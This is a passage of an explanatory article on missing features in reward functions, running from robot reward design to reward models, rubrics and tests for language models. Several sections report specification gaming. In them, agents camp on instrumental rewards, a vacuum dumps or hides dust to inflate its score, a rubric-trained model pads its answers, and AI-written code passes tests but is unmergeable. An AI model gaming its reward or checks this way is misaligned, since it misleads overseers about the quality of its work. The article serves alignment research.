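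FLEX also cannot learn from words how much a feature matters. If the person types "Stay even further away from the laptop" when FLEX already has the right feature, it ignores the request for a larger weight. The robot needs demonstrations or comparisons to learn that weight. Once the laptop is one of its features, the robot can use the diagnosis by Merker and colleagues to detect that the weight is still uncertain and ask about it.

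## Which features are most worth adding

A designer who has found several missing features rarely has time to add them all, since each needs a measurement, a weight and some testing. The designer could start with the most informative feature, but features can be informative in different ways. A feature can show where extra effort would help people most, how the agent behaved, or which plan is best. One that is useful for one of these purposes may be of little use for another.

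### Where a unit of resource does the most good

In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to show how harmful an incomplete proxy can be, the proxy has room for only J attributes. They choose these by sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the utility people gain from a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the amount of the limited resource that the increase uses up. Their ratio is the utility gained per unit of resource at the current state of the world.

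In the recommender example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, so ∂U/∂s is 1 for each. The constraint is the sum of their squares, so ∂C/∂s is 2s and the sensitivity is 1/(2s).

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being | Best pair for the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0.50 | 0.07 | Revenue and engagement |
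| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | None stands out |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.50 | Diversity and well-being |

Well-being has the same weight as revenue in people's utility in every row, but it is the lowest-priority feature to add in the first row and the highest-priority in the last.

Theorem 3 applies if the proxy contains the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities and scores them as true utility would with the other attributes held fixed. It guarantees a region around the current state in which any increase in the proxy also increases true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), for instance, moving one unit of the budget from diversity to revenue raises revenue by 0.41 and lowers diversity by 0.07. As the agent keeps making this trade, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, and past (5, 5, 5, 5) the trade lowers true utility.

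The theorem assumes an efficient agent, one that reduces an unmentioned attribute only when doing so lets it increase a mentioned one. A robot that breaks a vase it could have avoided without doing its task any worse violates this assumption. Without the assumption, the agent might destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch the agent off immediately.

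The ranking changes as the world changes, so the designer has to keep recalculating it and replacing the proxy. Utility rises in every round if the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions. But this is no longer guaranteed once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied, which can happen far from the best state. At (1, 1, 1, 9.8), for example, three attributes are tied as the most sensitive, so the rule can't pick two of them, even though utility is only 12.8 out of a possible 20.

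If the agent can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the designer should instead put the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy together, so that the agent can trade one for the other. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a proxy with revenue and well-being leads to (5, 1, 7, 5), where utility is 18. A second proxy with engagement and diversity leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions of this kind converge on the best achievable state.

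Sensitivity is defined in terms of true utility, which nobody has written down. But the designer only needs to know true utility near the current state, and can ask people whether they would give up a little diversity for the engagement that the same resources would produce. Measuring the selected attributes is harder. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the rule selects two attributes, including community well-being, which the designers left out because it was so difficult to measure.

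### Evidence about what the agent did

Economists have a different test, designed for an employer who can't watch an employee work and so pays according to an outcome that depends partly on luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the exact condition under which further information improves such a contract. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Course notes from Duke University (2025) state it for an outcome x, a second signal y and the agent's action a. The signal adds nothing if and only if x is a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) given a. This means that, for anyone who already knows x, the signal contains no further evidence about the action:

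P(y | x, a) = P(y | x) for every action a

Equivalently, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state that a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one action over another.

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot sees only whether the cup arrives full. The cup arrives full in 90% of careful trips and 60% of careless ones, so a full cup raises the odds that the trip was careful by a factor of 1.5. Weighing the same cup on a less accurate scale leaves that factor at 1.5, because the reading depends only on what is in the cup. A sensor on the laptop that detects a cup passing overhead is more useful. If, among trips with a full cup, the sensor detects nothing in 95% of the careful ones and 19% of the careless ones, then a full cup and no detection together raise the odds by a factor of 7.5.

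This principle can select features that nobody values for their own sake. For example, the reward for stacking Lego blocks counted the red block's height only when the arm was not touching it. Contact is harmless, but checking for it distinguishes a block that rests on something from one that the arm is holding up.

Holmstrom's original formulation of the informativeness principle uses a shortcut: it considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may fail when this shortcut is invalid. It also proves a corrected version, in which any signal that is informative in a suitably global sense has positive value, except in knife-edge cases.

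The principle has two limitations for a designer choosing between features. It gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't rank two features that both pass. It also assumes that the employer uses the new signal optimally, which may mean barely using it. The Duke notes point out that extra information can't hurt because one can always ignore it, but a designer who adds a feature and guesses its weight can make the reward function worse.

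### When an addition makes things worse

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply a 1991 result by Holmström and Paul Milgrom to AI. When a job combines several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite a 1994 paper by Baker and colleagues, in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about which repairs they need.

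The same thing can happen when a designer adds one of two missing features. Suppose a phone lies on the left of the table and a laptop on the right. The person dislikes a unit of closeness to the phone as much as a unit of length, and a unit of closeness to the laptop twice as much.

| Route | Length | Closeness to phone | Closeness to laptop | Length only | Length and phone | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
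| Left | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Right | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Long way round | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

When the reward includes only length, the robot goes left, which happens to be the best route. The designer then adds the phone, a feature people care about, with the right weight. The robot now goes right and carries the coffee over the laptop, the worst of the three outcomes. Any weight on the phone above 0.125 has this effect. If the designer also adds the laptop, the robot goes left again.

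The new feature in the reward was accurate, but it did harm because the robot could avoid the phone in ways that were worse for the laptop. So when an agent can easily trade two features against each other, the designer should add both or be cautious about adding either. If one of them can't be measured well, the designer can also put less weight on the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a driverless car, for which speed is easier to reward than cooperation with other drivers. They suggest the reward for speed may have to be weaker than it could be, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperation still has an effect.

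Leaving an easily measured feature out of the reward makes most sense when the agent already behaves reasonably, for instance because it learned by imitating people. An agent trained from scratch on a constant reward learns nothing, unlike a teacher on a fixed salary, who still teaches.

### Whether the feature could change the decision

Some features aren't worth adding, or measuring more precisely, because no plausible weight on them would change what the agent does. In the original three-route example, the detour is best whenever the weight on closeness, c, is above 0.43. If the designer already knows that c is between 1 and 5, narrowing the range further wouldn't change the route. If c could be anywhere between 0 and 5, it is worth asking the designer for a narrower range, because the detour may not be the best route.

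*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* builds a method on this idea. The agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state, and tightens these bounds by asking questions.

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, the worst-case loss compared with the best alternative. Also find the rival policy that an adversary would choose to make this loss as large as possible.
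2. Give every state and action a score, which is the gap between its bounds multiplied by how often one of these two policies visits it (whichever visits more).
3. Ask about the pair with the highest score, in the form "Is the reward here at least b?", where b is halfway between the bounds. Either answer halves the gap.
4. Repeat until the maximum regret is small enough.

A state that both policies avoid scores zero, even if its reward is very uncertain. Suppose one state has a gap of 8, but neither policy visits it more than 0.5 times on average. Another has a gap of 1 and gets 10 visits. The scores are 4 and 10, so the agent asks about the second state.

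In tests on 20 small random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards and a simulated user, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always asking about the widest gap left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the method brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

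Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use a similar score for choices between products with many attributes. It depends on how differently the recommended product and its strongest rival score on an attribute. For a linear reward, the same idea gives

score of feature i = |difference in feature i between the two plans| × (width of the range for its weight) / 2

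The coffee robot's direct route and detour differ by 0.7 in closeness to the laptop. If the laptop's weight, c, could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the laptop's score is 1.4. An apple's weight might be anywhere from −5 to 5, but if the two routes differ by only 0.05 in closeness to the apple, its score is 0.25. The laptop ranks first even though the robot is less certain about the apple's weight.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested several kinds of question on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 378 unknown numbers. Questions about a few attributes at a time cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 answers. Questions about complete cars, which are harder to answer, were needed only to reduce it to zero.

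### Features that only the user can define

These methods take the list of attributes as given, but people often care about something that isn't on it. *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2009) gives the example of a "safe" car. A parent with small children, a single professional who likes fast cars and a family that often drives in the mountains may each mean something different by "safe", so a seller can't simply add a safety column to the catalogue.

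Boutilier and colleagues assume that each user's definition is some combination of catalogue features, such as side airbags. The value of a car x is then

u(x) = r(x) + p · c(x)

Here r(x) is what the car is worth to the user apart from safety, c(x) is 1 if the car meets the user's definition of safe and 0 otherwise, and p is the bonus for safety. The program learns the definition by asking the user whether particular cars are safe and ruling out definitions that conflict with the answers. It stops once it can recommend a car with acceptably low regret.

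The program can often stop asking questions before it learns what the user means by "safe". Suppose the best car in the catalogue is worth 50 without the bonus, and the bonus is 10. If the answers so far show that no car worth more than 38 could count as safe, the best safe car is worth at most 48 with the bonus, so the program can recommend the 50-point car. In general, the definition stops mattering once every car that might satisfy it is worth at least p less than the best car, where p is the bonus and both values are measured without it.

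This version assumes that r and p are known. A follow-up, *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010), covers the case where the program has to learn the definition and the user's other preferences together.

A designer can also use the calculation to quickly reject a candidate feature before building a sensor for it. The designer estimates the largest bonus or penalty the feature could plausibly add, then compares it with the gap in reward between the agent's current plan and the best plan that would benefit from adding the feature. If the gap is larger, the designer can put off adding the feature.

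But it can wait only as long as the options stay the same. While the table was bare, closeness to a laptop had no effect on any decision and the robot's regret was zero whatever c was, but that changed once someone put a laptop down. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) covers policies whose available options change over time, and warns that a low regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. Its goal is therefore to learn people's weights themselves. Regret can still guide the questions if the agent calculates it over every possible direction of the weights instead of over today's options. To get the weights within 0.1 of the true ones, for instance, this stricter regret has to fall to 0.005.

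### Ends and means

People also care about things that are useful only as steps towards something else, and adding these to a reward is dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with just three states to show how dangerous it is.

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability, ε.
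- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

Say M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step, the most it can. To encourage progress, the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, one-twentieth of M. Under this proxy, moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

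The bonus is small next to 100, but the agent can collect it at every step, while it can reach the terminal goal only about once in a hundred steps. In this example, any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for a large enough M and a small enough ε, even a slight mixture of means and ends in the reward produces the worst outcome. They expect the same problem wherever the agent can only rarely revisit the states people value most but can keep returning to an unrewarding state on the way to them.

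A real case comes from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key. The reward it had learned from people was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed up and stayed there.

The reward for ladders in that experiment was unintended. When people compare two short clips, they naturally prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but a standard learning method treats this as a preference for what the clip itself shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, the method learns each state's long-term value instead of its reward, even with unlimited data.

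Before adding a feature, the designer should ask whether people would be satisfied if the agent produced it indefinitely and nothing else followed. For example, nobody would be satisfied with a robot that only stood on ladders. The informativeness principle doesn't include this check, and a designer who followed it would often add a measure of progress, because progress is good evidence that the agent is trying. If the agent needs such a measure in order to learn, the designer can use potential-based shaping, which takes back the reward when the agent loses progress.

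### Missing features compared with extra ones

If the designer can't tell whether a feature matters, simulations by Milli and colleagues give good support for adding it. They simulated a robot that learns from a person's orders and concluded that having too many features is far better than having too few. Robots with irrelevant extra features still earned more reward than a robot that obeyed every order, and with enough orders they did as well as possible. Robots with missing features sometimes did worse than the obedient one. Extra features also made the robot more likely to obey, while missing ones made it less obedient than it should have been.

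Peng and colleagues found that extra features hurt performance. In three simple mazes, where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, their method of adding one feature at a time scored between 0.99 and 1.00. When a language model instead listed all the features at the start, including irrelevant ones, the scores were between 0.77 and 0.90.

The two studies differ in how much the learner could find out about each weight. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot received many orders, and every feature value was drawn independently. An irrelevant feature therefore varied without affecting the person's choices, and its estimated weight shrank towards zero. Peng and colleagues used very few demonstrations (three per task on their real robot), and the objects in a scene stayed in place. In such data, two distances can rise and fall together, so the learner can't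 tell which one matters.

Suppose, in the three-route table, that an apple lies next to the laptop in every demonstration, so the cup is always equally close to both. The demonstrations then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is −2. A learner that penalizes large weights will set each to −1, and its reward will match the true one perfectly until someone moves the apple next to the detour.

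| Route | Length | Closeness to laptop | Closeness to apple | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Detour | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| Long way round | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

The robot carries the coffee over the laptop to keep it away from an apple. A few demonstrations with the apple somewhere else would have prevented this. If the distances to the apple and the laptop had been strongly correlated but not identical, more of the same data would also have helped, but slowly. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of r multiplies the amount of data needed for a given precision by 1 / (1 − r²). At r = 0.95, that is about ten times as much data.

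The error from an extra feature shrinks as varied data accumulate, but the error from a missing feature can remain however much data the designer collects. A designer with thousands of varied choices to learn from can reasonably include doubtful features. If the only data are three demonstrations in one room, each doubtful feature is a serious risk, and it is safer to add them one at a time and check each on a new layout.

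The value of adding a feature also depends on whether the agent can satisfy it without giving up anything else. Peng and colleagues found a smaller gap between the methods when the missing feature was the angle of the cup, since a robot can keep a cup upright while still staying away from the other things it should avoid.

None of this applies to weights set by hand. Milli and colleagues' robot could discover that a feature was irrelevant because it estimated the feature's weight from evidence. If a designer or a language model adds a doubtful feature and picks the wrong weight for it, running the agent longer won't correct that weight.

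### Choosing among three candidates

Suppose a robot vacuum earns one point for every gram of dust it collects, and the room contains 50 grams. It has learned to empty its bin onto the floor and vacuum up the same dust again. The designer is considering adding three features to the reward: the dust left on the floor at the end, the minutes spent brushing, and the number of times the robot disturbs the cat by passing its bowl.

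| Plan | Dust collected | Dust left on floor | Minutes brushing | Passes by the bowl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean once and stop | 45 g | 5 g | 30 | 2 |
| Dump and collect again | 120 g | 20 g | 60 | 2 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 g | 50 g | 0 | 0 |

Brushing time is good evidence of dumping, which 60 minutes of brushing clearly indicates. But brushing is a means to an end, and no weight on brushing time fixes the reward. The weight has to be below −2.5 points a minute to make dumping worse than cleaning once, but at any weight below −1.5 the robot does better to stay in the dock than to clean. The designer could still use brushing time as an alarm for dumping.

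The cat's bowl is a real concern, but both cleaning plans pass it twice, so a penalty for passing it can't affect the choice between them. A penalty of more than 60 points a pass would stop the dumping, but only because the robot would stay in the dock. The feature may matter in a room where the robot can avoid the bowl.

The remaining feature is the dust left on the floor, which people do care about for its own sake. A penalty of one point per gram isn't enough, because dumping would still win by 100 points to 40. The penalty would have to be above 5 points per gram, or above 17 if the robot learned to dump faster and collect 300 grams. The original feature causes this problem, because it rewards collecting dust, which is only a means to a clean floor. If the designer removes it and scores only the dust left behind, the three plans get −5, −20 and −50, which is the right order.

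Sensitivity can then help decide when to add the bowl. Suppose a one-minute detour would spare the cat both passes, and the owner would accept one extra gram of dust for that. While the floor is dirty, a minute of cleaning removes about 1.5 grams, so cleaning is the better use of the minute. Once the floor is nearly clean and a minute removes only 0.3 grams, the detour is worth more, and the bowl should be the next feature added.

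The designer still has to decide how to measure the dust. With a camera, the robot could sweep 48 grams under the rug, leave 2 grams in view and score −2, a higher score than it would get by cleaning properly. Weighing the bin once, at the end of the job, gives 45 grams for cleaning, 30 for dumping and nothing for sweeping dust under the rug.

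## Missing criteria in rewards for language models

Anyone who reads the coffee robot's reward can see that it has no term for the laptop, but rewards for language models are often harder to check. Here the agent is a model that answers prompts, and developers usually score its answers with a preference model, a rubric or a set of program tests.

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers people would choose. People don't write its features and can't identify them simply by inspecting the network. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) examines how one such model compared two answers to a request about a phone number. The model gave the higher score to the answer that kept the owner's details private, as people would want. But when the researchers made that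 answer less relevant or less assertive, its score fell below that of the answer that tried to identify the owner. The researchers concluded that the model was scoring manner and helpfulness without accounting for the privacy risk.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually with weights, that another language model uses to grade each answer. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues count as useful, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility.

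When program tests determine the reward, its features are whatever the tests check. Suppose a test checks that a program returns 2 as the median of the list 3, 1, 2. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle number passes, even if it reorders the user's list. A program that sorts a copy also passes, and most programmers would prefer it.

The two limewater answers meet the same criterion and the two median programs pass the same test, so changing the weights could not give different scores to the two answers or to the two programs. By the ranking criterion, both rewards are missing a feature.

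### Finding out what annotators reward

Annotators, the people who compare answers, rarely write down their reasons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) recover some of those reasons without starting from a list of candidates. Their three-step method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal representation into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

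1. Convert the two answers in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. Train the autoencoder to rebuild this difference from 32 features, with about four active per pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe how the answers differ. Keep the description only if another model, working from the description alone, can label new pairs in a way that correlates with the feature.
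3. Use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affects the chance that annotators choose an answer, after accounting for length.

The first two steps ignore the annotators' choices, so developers can run them before paying anyone to compare answers. These steps show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both answers in every pair are equally secular, for example, the choices can't show whether annotators prefer secular answers. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction but compared different kinds of pairs. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

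Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. Besides the five in the table, they included PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in how often annotators choose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
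| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

LMArena's users often voted for an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. A reward model trained on their votes was right only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

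The result for sustainability has a different explanation. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with the question. General hostility to the environment is unlikely, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability and then apply the penalty where the topic is relevant, just as a robot could learn to avoid an apple because the apple was always next to the laptop.

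On average, the features captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the reasons that some annotators had written down, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the list is incomplete. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. Their method would therefore be poor at revealing that annotators overlook factual errors.

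When a search finds no features, the result is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features, such as length and formatting, in a benchmark for reward models. In one part of the benchmark, none of the 95 candidates was significant. The search couldn't show whether there was no feature to find or there was one that the candidates couldn't express.

### Testing a reward model by rewriting answers

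Besides studying the data to see what a reward model could have learned, developers need to find out what it did learn. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that the autoencoder's features describe the model's processing. Jiang and colleagues instead treat the model as a black box and change the answers it scores.

The researchers start with 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity and length. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on that attribute and the rejected answer to make it better, changing as little else as possible. The researchers then record how often each kind of rewrite reverses the reward model's preference.

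Rewrites that don't reverse the preference can also reveal a missing criterion. If making answers more harmful almost never changes which one scores higher, harmlessness may be missing from the reward. The scores also need checking, because a rewrite can lower an answer's score without changing the ranking.

One of the three reward models was trained on harmlessness comparisons, and its preferences were the most sensitive to harmful rewrites. In the phone-number example, only two rewrites reversed its preference, one that changed sensitivity and one that changed informativeness. The method also exposed an unexpected fault in this model. When someone asked about betting on dog fights, the model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o had made it disrespectful.

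A fixed list of 15 attributes can't reveal an attribute missing from the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model propose explanations for a reward model's choices, then tests those explanations with altered answers. It identified six suspicious patterns from 50 pairs of answers, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against these patterns generally made three reward models less susceptible to superficial cues. However, the reward should ignore these features, and explaining a reward model's choices can't reveal a feature that it wrongly ignores.

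### Disagreement as a sign of hidden context

Sometimes the missing variable is outside the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

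Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. A standard reward model cannot distinguish these comparisons from those of one slightly careless person who prefers not to hear about grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The score reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, so a bigger dataset of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

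It is possible to detect that something is missing, though. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, and training makes the observed choices as likely as possible. The researchers then calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

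An r² near 1 means the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in how people value them. A low r² suggests that people value the same answer differently for reasons outside the text.

To test this, they used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When they combined the two datasets without telling the model which instruction applied, the r² fell to 0.53.

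The researchers also tried a cautious reward that scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, similar to planning for the worst plausible weights. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, one version of this reward scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

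A low r² can result from a hidden variable or from random carelessness, and it doesn't show which variable is hidden. Developers can narrow down the cause by recording who made each choice and under which instructions. Movva and colleagues used the annotator records in Community Alignment to look for preferences that vary from person to person. Annotators generally disliked paragraphs where a bulleted list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Giving each annotator their own weight for this feature improved the prediction of their other choices by only about 1% after 16 conversations.

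### Checking a rubric for gaps

A rubric looks much more like the linear rewards used in robotics. In the usual version, a grader marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Undesirable features have negative weights. Since the criteria are explicit, developers can test whether any weights would reproduce a person's choices. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) runs this test on comparisons from 80 evaluators. It starts with every permissible set of weights and uses each comparison to rule some out.

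Suppose a rubric scores answers on accuracy and clarity. In one pair of answers, someone chooses the one that is one point more accurate and one point less clear, so accuracy must have the larger weight. In another pair, they choose the answer that is one point clearer and one point less accurate, so no weights fit both choices. The person may have made a mistake, their preferences may not follow a weighted sum of the criteria, or the second pair may have differed in something the rubric omits, such as a safety warning.

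Another check compares graders that have the rubric with graders that don't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using rubrics and a strong grader. Language models that judged the answers by the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged overall quality without it preferred the original.

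The trained model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, but it got worse at factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness. A longer answer with more claims can meet more of the criteria that check for content, and the rubrics did too little to penalise errors and padding. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. Still, when these judges disagree with the rubric, developers have good reason to read the answers and look for a missing criterion.

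### Adding criteria during training

A developer who writes a rubric before training has to guess what the model will do. OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, instead updates the rubric as the model changes. At each training step, it does the following.

1. Take answers to the same prompt from the current model and from a reference model, which can be the original model or the version from the previous step.
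2. Show a separate language model one answer from each, along with the existing rubric. Ask it to list the differences the rubric doesn't cover and turn the important ones into criteria with weights.
3. Repeat this for eight pairs and merge criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. Score the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and use the scores to update the model.

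A language model can name a feature missing from a robot's reward function by comparing good and bad trajectories. Comparing answers serves the same purpose, but nobody has said which answer is better, so the language model must also judge whether each difference is good or bad.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, the trained model won 55.0% of the time with OnlineRubrics and 46.4% with fixed, human-written rubrics. It won 48.1% of the time when the extra criteria came from single answers, so comparing answers to find criteria helped. However, much of the improvement may come from longer answers. With a correction for length, the win rates were 30.4% with OnlineRubrics, 28.0% with fixed rubrics and 28.2% before any training. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 38.1%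 with OnlineRubrics and 36.2% with fixed rubrics.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for adding criteria. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, and shows that the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the unlisted ones. This favours adding the missing criteria with the largest weights first. But this is only an upper limit, and the actual error can still grow after a correct addition, as it did when the coffee robot's designer added the phone but not the laptop.

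*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) used evolving rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each question from search results, and these stay in use throughout. During training, the language model adds criteria based on the strengths and faults it finds in a group of answers from the model being trained. For example, it can add a criterion that penalises copying text word for word from sources, which a model might do to score well on citations. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

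Shao and colleagues keep the list short by retaining the evolving criteria whose scores vary most between answers. This is efficient because training compares answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that gives them all the same score has no effect on training. But this method also drops criteria that every answer fails, and these may describe exactly what the model still needs to learn.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing only criteria that every current answer fully meets. A language model looks for remaining differences in quality between the answers and writes the replacements, and the grader rescores the same answers before the model being trained learns from them. On writing video scripts, the method's average score was 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Replacements that penalised a fault the trained model had shown gained 3.8 points,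 compared with 2.0 for those that rewarded a desirable quality. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which could have favoured the method, but people who compared scripts without knowing their source also preferred the ones it produced.

Changing a rubric doesn't necessarily help. Tian and colleagues adapted the method from *DR Tulu* to video scripts, and it scored 70.4, below the fixed rubrics. The model may also stop meeting a criterion once it is replaced, although in their tests it mostly kept meeting the earlier requirements.

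### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

The gap between tests and people's judgement is large for code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured it in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

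Maintainers can be inconsistent, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divides each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores.

The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that later models write noticeably better code. The size of the gap has probably changed, but the tests still don't check everything a maintainer looks for.

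Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. More tests can help detect the first two problems. In the median example, the developer could add a test that the user's list is unchanged. But if a program duplicates a function the project already has, its output may still be perfect, and testing that output won't reveal the duplication. The developer needs another measure, such as a code-quality rubric or a maintainer's review.

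Extra tests can also penalise things that don't matter. A test might require the exact error message "list is empty" when the instructions never specified the wording, and reject a good program that prints "no values given". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects are often too strict in this way, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. Each new test is therefore worth running on several different programs that maintainers would accept. If it rejects any of them, it is measuring an irrelevant feature.

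### Blind spots in the model that proposes criteria

If the model that writes new criteria has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model in training, it may never identify what is missing. In the limewater example, sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the reaction is not specific to carbon dioxide. A model without this information could add a criterion that rewards the false statement that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky.

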